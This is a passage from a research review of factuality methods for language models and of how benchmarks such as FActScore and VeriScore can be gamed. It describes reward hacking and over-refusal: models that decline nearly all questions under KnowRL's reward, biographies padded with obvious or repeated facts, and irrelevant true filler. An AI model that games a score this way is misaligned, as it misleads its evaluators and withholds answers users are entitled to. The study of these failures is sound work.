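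This is the best evidence here that prompting alone can raise the score without removing correct detail. However, it comes from the method's inventors, and the method takes a lot of computation because the model has to compare each fact with nine other texts. Wang and colleagues could save some of that computation by using fewer drafts, and the 70B model still reached 70.4 with only two.

### Changing how the model picks its words

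A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a program can read a next-word prediction from any of them. *DoLa* (2023), short for "decoding by contrasting layers", introduced a decoding method that compares a late layer with an earlier one. As *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) describes it, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final layer's at each step, then subtracts that layer's scores for each candidate word from the final layer's. This raises words that gain support in the later layers and lowers words that scored well from the start. The method assumes that factual knowledge enters the prediction mainly in the later layers.

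Inference-time intervention shifts the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers train simple classifiers to find the parts of the model whose activations best separate true statements from false ones. As the model writes, they shift those activations in the direction associated with true statements. When Tian and colleagues compared this method with FactTune, they used facts labelled by FActScore to find that direction. FActScore was therefore a training signal as well as the test, although the model's weights stayed the same.

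The table gives their results on biographies as the average numbers of correct and incorrect facts and the percentage of facts that are correct. All the results come from the 2023 preprint, and all the models have 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Llama-1 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.78 / 12.16 (56.8%) | 12.19 / 5.19 (70.1%) |
| SFT with inference-time intervention | 11.67 / 6.69 (66.9%) | 18.50 / 5.75 (76.0%) |
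| SFT with DoLa | 11.75 / 3.84 (75.4%) | 13.41 / 5.84 (69.6%) |
| FactTune-FS | 14.81 / 3.75 (81.2%) | 17.06 / 2.00 (89.5%) |
| FactTune-FS with DoLa | 12.44 / 2.00 (86.4%) | 16.22 / 2.65 (86.5%) |

DoLa removed two-thirds of Llama-1's errors and lost two correct facts, but it did not help Llama-2. The Llama-1 gain may be partly due to a weak baseline, since the SFT model scored much higher in the conference version.

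On Llama-1, inference-time intervention cut errors by almost half but lost two correct facts. On Llama-2, it raised the score by making the model write more, adding six correct facts and about half an error per biography. For someone who wants detail, that is arguably better than reaching a similar score by removing claims.

Combining DoLa with FactTune also had mixed results. Llama-1's score rose from 81.2% to 86.4%, but it produced over two fewer correct facts per biography. Llama-2's score fell from 89.5% to 86.5%, with fewer correct facts and more errors.

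DoLa did better on Llama-2-Chat, raising the score from 74.8% to 80.2%, with two more correct facts and one fewer error. But Kang and colleagues found no such gain on Llama-2-Chat. The 7B model stayed at 36.8% and the 13B model went from 40.3% to 40.1%. They tested on the 183 people from the FActScore data, many of them obscure, while Tian and colleagues got their gain on 59 well-known people. DoLa may help only when the model already knows the facts, or the gain on 59 people may have been partly luck.

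Other work also gives reasons to doubt that DoLa is reliable across models. *Steering off Course* (2025) notes that the original results covered only Llama 1. In its tests of short factual questions and choosing the right continuation of a text, DoLa made some metrics slightly worse for Qwen 2 7B and Llama 2 70B. The paper also found that, in several models, correct and incorrect answers began to gain probability at the same layer. If that is typical, subtracting an early layer does little to separate them. For long answers, *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reports that DoLa significantly lowered precision in some model architectures.

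### Asking for a chosen level of accuracy

None of these methods lets a user decide how much detail to give up for accuracy. *Factuality on Demand* tests the obvious approach of asking the model for a given level of accuracy. The researchers added a sentence to the biography prompt telling Mistral 7B Instruct to output only information it was, say, 90% confident in. They then counted how many biographies reached that level of factual precision. The test again covered 183 people.

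| Share of biographies reaching the level | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Request in the prompt | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Request in the prompt, after fine-tuning | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Asking achieved nothing. The small drops amount to two or three biographies and could easily be chance.

The researchers did retrain the model. To make the training data, they had it write biographies of 450 people and rate its confidence in each fact. They then removed the least certain facts until the FActScore reached a chosen level, and GPT-4 merged the remaining facts into a readable text. Repeating this for levels from 10% to 100% gave 3,302 training examples, each pairing a requested level with a biography that met it.

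Fine-tuning helped most at the strictest level, raising the share of biographies with only supported facts from zero to 23.6%. At the 90% level, the share that met the target more than doubled, but only to one in eight. At the 80% level, only about five more biographies met the target.

Given these figures, a user who wants 80% accuracy would do better to request 100%, since a biography with only supported facts also meets the 80% level. The likely reason is that a model can reach 100% more often by writing very little. If each fact independently has a 90% chance of being right, a biography with ten facts is fully correct about 35% of the time, and one with three facts about 73% of the time.

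The paper plots the number of facts against accuracy but doesn't give counts for each level, so it is harder to tell how much detail was lost at each one. According to its description of the curves, the fine-tuned model gave somewhat more facts than the prompted one at about 90% accuracy. Without the counts, a user can't tell whether a fully accurate biography is a useful short summary or just a name, a nationality and a profession.

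## Can a model raise the score without becoming more truthful or useful?

A model can raise its FActScore by saying less, repeating obvious facts, or adding true facts that have little to do with the question. Researchers have trained models that do each of these, sometimes on purpose.

### Saying less

KnowRL, a 2026 method, uses reinforcement learning to teach a reasoning model the limits of its knowledge. In its published results, accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 1.92% to 4.56%. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 of these questions and found a similar rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%. But this accuracy figure, like FActScore, leaves out questions the model declines. After training, the share of questions the model declined rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two.

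KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering scores $3p - 1$ on average, so declining scores higher whenever $p$ is below two-thirds. In four of the training runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model came to refuse 97% to 100% of questions. A run that followed the published recipe more closely, with a round of supervised fine-tuning first, kept refusals near 0.2%, so this incentive doesn't always lead to widespread refusal.

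Long answers can lose facts in the same way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 14B with several rewards. When the only factual reward was the average estimated truthfulness of the claims, FActScore on biographies rose from 46.8% to 69.6%, but recall on LongWiki, a benchmark of long answers based on Wikipedia, fell from 0.661 to 0.369. Recall held steady on two other benchmarks, but on the harder one, Factory, GPT-4.1 chose the trained model's answers over the original model's only 15.3% of the time.

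Fact counts don't always explain such a preference. Li and colleagues also used FActScore as the reward for an already fine-tuned model. Its score rose from 48.7% to 57.6% and its recall on the LongFact benchmark hardly changed, but it won only 29.6% of LongFact comparisons against the model it started from.

### Repeating the obvious

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by stating ten times that he is human. Ten facts are just enough to avoid the length penalty.

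To test this weakness, they had Mistral 7B Instruct write two kinds of bad biography. One kind contained only obvious facts, and the other repeated easy facts in different words. A repetitive biography of the footballer Adil Rami, for example, might state that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and plays in a football league. They then fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, to produce such biographies when given the ordinary biography prompt.

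| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher than Mistral did with ordinary biographies, although it stores far less information about the people described. It did worse with repetition, probably because a model needs at least one fact about a person to repeat.

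In another test, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies and made about half of the supported facts false. When they added enough obvious or repetitive sentences, these corrupted texts got higher FActScores than the originals.

CORE, their remedy, filters the list of claims before the fact-checking step. It keeps the set of claims with the highest total informativeness, on the condition that no claim in the set follows from another:

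$$\max_x \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{with } x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ if claim } i \text{ implies claim } j \text{ or the reverse.}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if CORE keeps claim $i$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ measures how surprising the claim is, given statements that are true of almost anyone in a biography, such as "this is a person" or "this person is famous". It is the negative logarithm of the claim's estimated probability, so a claim with a 95% probability has a weight of about 0.05 and one with a 1% probability, 4.6. CORE also drops claims that follow directly from the generic statements.

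With CORE, all four kinds of bad biography scored below Mistral's ordinary ones, and the corrupted texts no longer scored higher than the originals. The filter depends on other models to judge which claims follow from which, and Jiang and colleagues don't expect it to stop every trick.

These experiments show that a model can inflate its FActScore in this way, but not that ordinary factuality training causes it to. One rerun by Amatya and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained a small Gemma model with FactAlign, which labels both whole responses and single sentences as good or bad, and the share of responses that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%.

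### Adding facts that don't answer the question

VeriScore fixes some of FActScore's problems but not this one. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed it for texts that mix facts with advice, opinion or fiction. Whereas FActScore tries to check everything in a text, VeriScore extracts only claims about a specific event or state, using the neighbouring sentences to work out whom a word like "he" refers to. It then searches Google for each claim, and a model judges whether the results support it. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claim lists to those of SAFE, an earlier metric that adapted FActScore's extraction prompt, in 93% of judgments.

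VeriScore also penalizes short answers. If a response has $S$ supported claims out of $T$, its precision is $P = S/T$, its recall is $R = \min(S/K, 1)$, and its score is

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims models make for prompts of the same kind. With $K = 20$, a biography with five claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a score of 0.40. But any supported claim counts towards both precision and recall, whatever it is about.

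In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, researchers mostly at Meta used VeriScore as a reward in online reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model keeps writing new responses, and the training program reinforces those that score above the average for their prompt. The researchers first had to cut VeriScore's running time from about two minutes per response to under five seconds.

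In an early experiment, the model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and instead gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail, but almost none of it was about Wildes.

Their reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ therefore has three parts:

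$$\mathcal{R}(y \mid x) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\,y \succ y_{\text{ref}}\,],$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total number of claims. The first part rewards precision and the second rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a judge model prefers the response to one from a reference model, which is meant to keep answers relevant. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

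The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with different combinations of these parts. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, only one of which consists of biographies. The win rates are against the original model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Reward | Precision | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
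| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The win rate fell even though the number of supported facts rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The researchers attribute the lower win rate to less relevant facts. The answers did not become much shorter, which the paper warns can happen when a model is trained on precision alone. The $+1$ in the denominator probably helped to prevent this, since three supported claims out of three earn 0.75 and thirty out of thirty earn 0.97.

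Adding a reward for detail made the problem worse. Precision and detail both improved, but the win rate dropped to 36.9%, and the answers contained more statements that were true but general and less pertinent. On precision and the number of supported facts alone, this model would rank best of the first four in the table.

Replacing the detail reward with the relevance judge raised the win rate to 54.4%, and precision was only 1.6 points lower than with training on precision alone. The judge compares overall quality, so the higher win rate doesn't prove that every remaining fact was relevant. Training and evaluation used different models, but the reward and the final precision figures both came from VeriScore, and no humans checked the answers.

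On biographies alone, the version with precision and relevance raised precision from 25.9% to 47.1% and supported facts from 10.3 to 14.8, and its win rate was 59.8%. By these measures, the biographies became more accurate, more detailed and more helpful, although more than half of their claims were still unsupported.

Averaged over the six benchmarks, a model trained with DPO on pairs of similar length had almost the same precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%. The DPO pairs contained no relevance signal, so a fairer comparison is with online training on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%.

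### An independent test of five methods

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a reproduction of FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which they call FactGRPO. FAITH estimates whether a model knows the answer to a question, writes that estimate into the prompt and trains the model with reinforcement learning.

Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each method's published experiments, and none reproduced in full. FLAME did improve factuality. Their 70-billion-parameter version scored 54.2 on biographies, against 51.6 for standard training, but this gain is less than half the published one. Its win rate against the standard model was 37.7%, far below the published 51.2%, so the claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness did not reproduce. They had to replace the unreleased reward models and a retired judge model, which may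 account for part of the gap.

FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points, but a replication trained without some of the original data got worse. FAITH's reinforcement learning stage improved precision on short questions by 0.33 points on average, compared with 1.20 in the original paper.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each of the five methods and scored the outputs with VeriScore. The table shows the results on 490 biography prompts. For the last column, a language model removed claims from the count of supported facts if they were irrelevant to the prompt.

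| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision with relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 |

No method gave a substantial gain over the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per response. Its supervised stage trained the model on short answers to quiz-like questions and cut the average biography from 274 words to three. FactGRPO had a statistically significant gain of 0.017 in F1 after relevance filtering, but the gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues raised $K$ from 20 to 23.

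Filler claims, which are true and supported but don't address the prompt, appeared in 178 to 223 of the 490 responses for each method except FAITH, which had one. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, an early FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 out of 1 for precision. The relevance judge can add at most 0.1 to the reward, so a biography of Suarez with half its claims supported would have received a reward of only about 0.6, even with the judge's approval.

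Amatya and colleagues present filler as a form of reward hacking, but their figures don't show that training produced it. The FactGRPO reward does rise with the number of filler claims. However, the relevance filter lowered FactGRPO's precision by only 4.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the untrained model, and FactGRPO had filler in 36% of its responses, the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers. The untrained model already tended to change the subject when it had little information about a person, and the reward did not discourage this.

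The filter's "irrelevant" verdicts are often wrong. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims and, where they agreed with each other, confirmed only 55% of those verdicts. The true loss of precision from filler is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

The choice of source affected precision more than the choice of method did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. FactGRPO also moved from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it. An article about one person is unlikely to support general facts about a profession, so this check may also have screened out some filler.

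The reproduction has several limits:

- FactTune and Chain-of-Verification were not among the five methods, so it doesn't overturn their results. FactTune's human check on biographies still stands.
- The common benchmark used a small model and trained only a small set of added weights. Larger models or full fine-tuning could give different results.
- Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs.
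- FactGRPO had 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number. Its weak result says little about what full training would achieve.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) also found smaller gains from the FactGRPO reward than the original test did. In *Only Say What You Know*, they used the reward as a baseline for their own method on five models. Precision on biographies rose by 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.8 for Qwen3 14B, but fell for the other three models. Llama's recall also rose, from 60.7% to 76.0%, so its biographies did gain supported facts.

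### Two newer repairs

Li and colleagues propose a knowledge-consistency reward, which uses a checklist of facts for the model to cover. Before training, the original model answers each question eight times, and a program builds the checklist from the claims that Wikipedia supports, leaving out duplicates and unimportant items. During training, the model is rewarded for covering the checklist and not contradicting it. A second model estimates the truthfulness of each claim, including those not on the checklist.

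This rewards the model for including important facts, and repeating a fact doesn't cover any more of the list. With Qwen2.5 14B, FActScore on biographies rose from 46.8% to 61.2%, compared with 54.8% when FActScore itself was the reward. Recall on LongWiki rose slightly, from 0.661 to 0.681. The starting point was a pre-trained model not yet tuned to follow instructions, which left a lot of room for improvement. The instruction-tuned version gained less, rising from 61.1% to 65.0%.

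Luo and colleagues instead use calibration-aware generation, which lets a model reason through doubtful material without including it in its answer. They use VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer using only the reliable steps. They then train the model on these examples to label its own reasoning and leave the unreliable steps out of its answer.

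On biographies, Llama 3.1 8B's precision rose from 41.4% to 52.2% and its recall from 60.7% to 77.0%. Qwen3 8B's precision rose from 30.7% to 45.6%, but its recall fell from 65.2% to 57.9%, so its answers became more accurate partly because they contained less information. Across the three Qwen3 models, answers became 56% to 63% shorter. VeriScore's recall stops rising once a response reaches $K$ supported claims, so it can miss some of the detail lost when longer answers are shortened.
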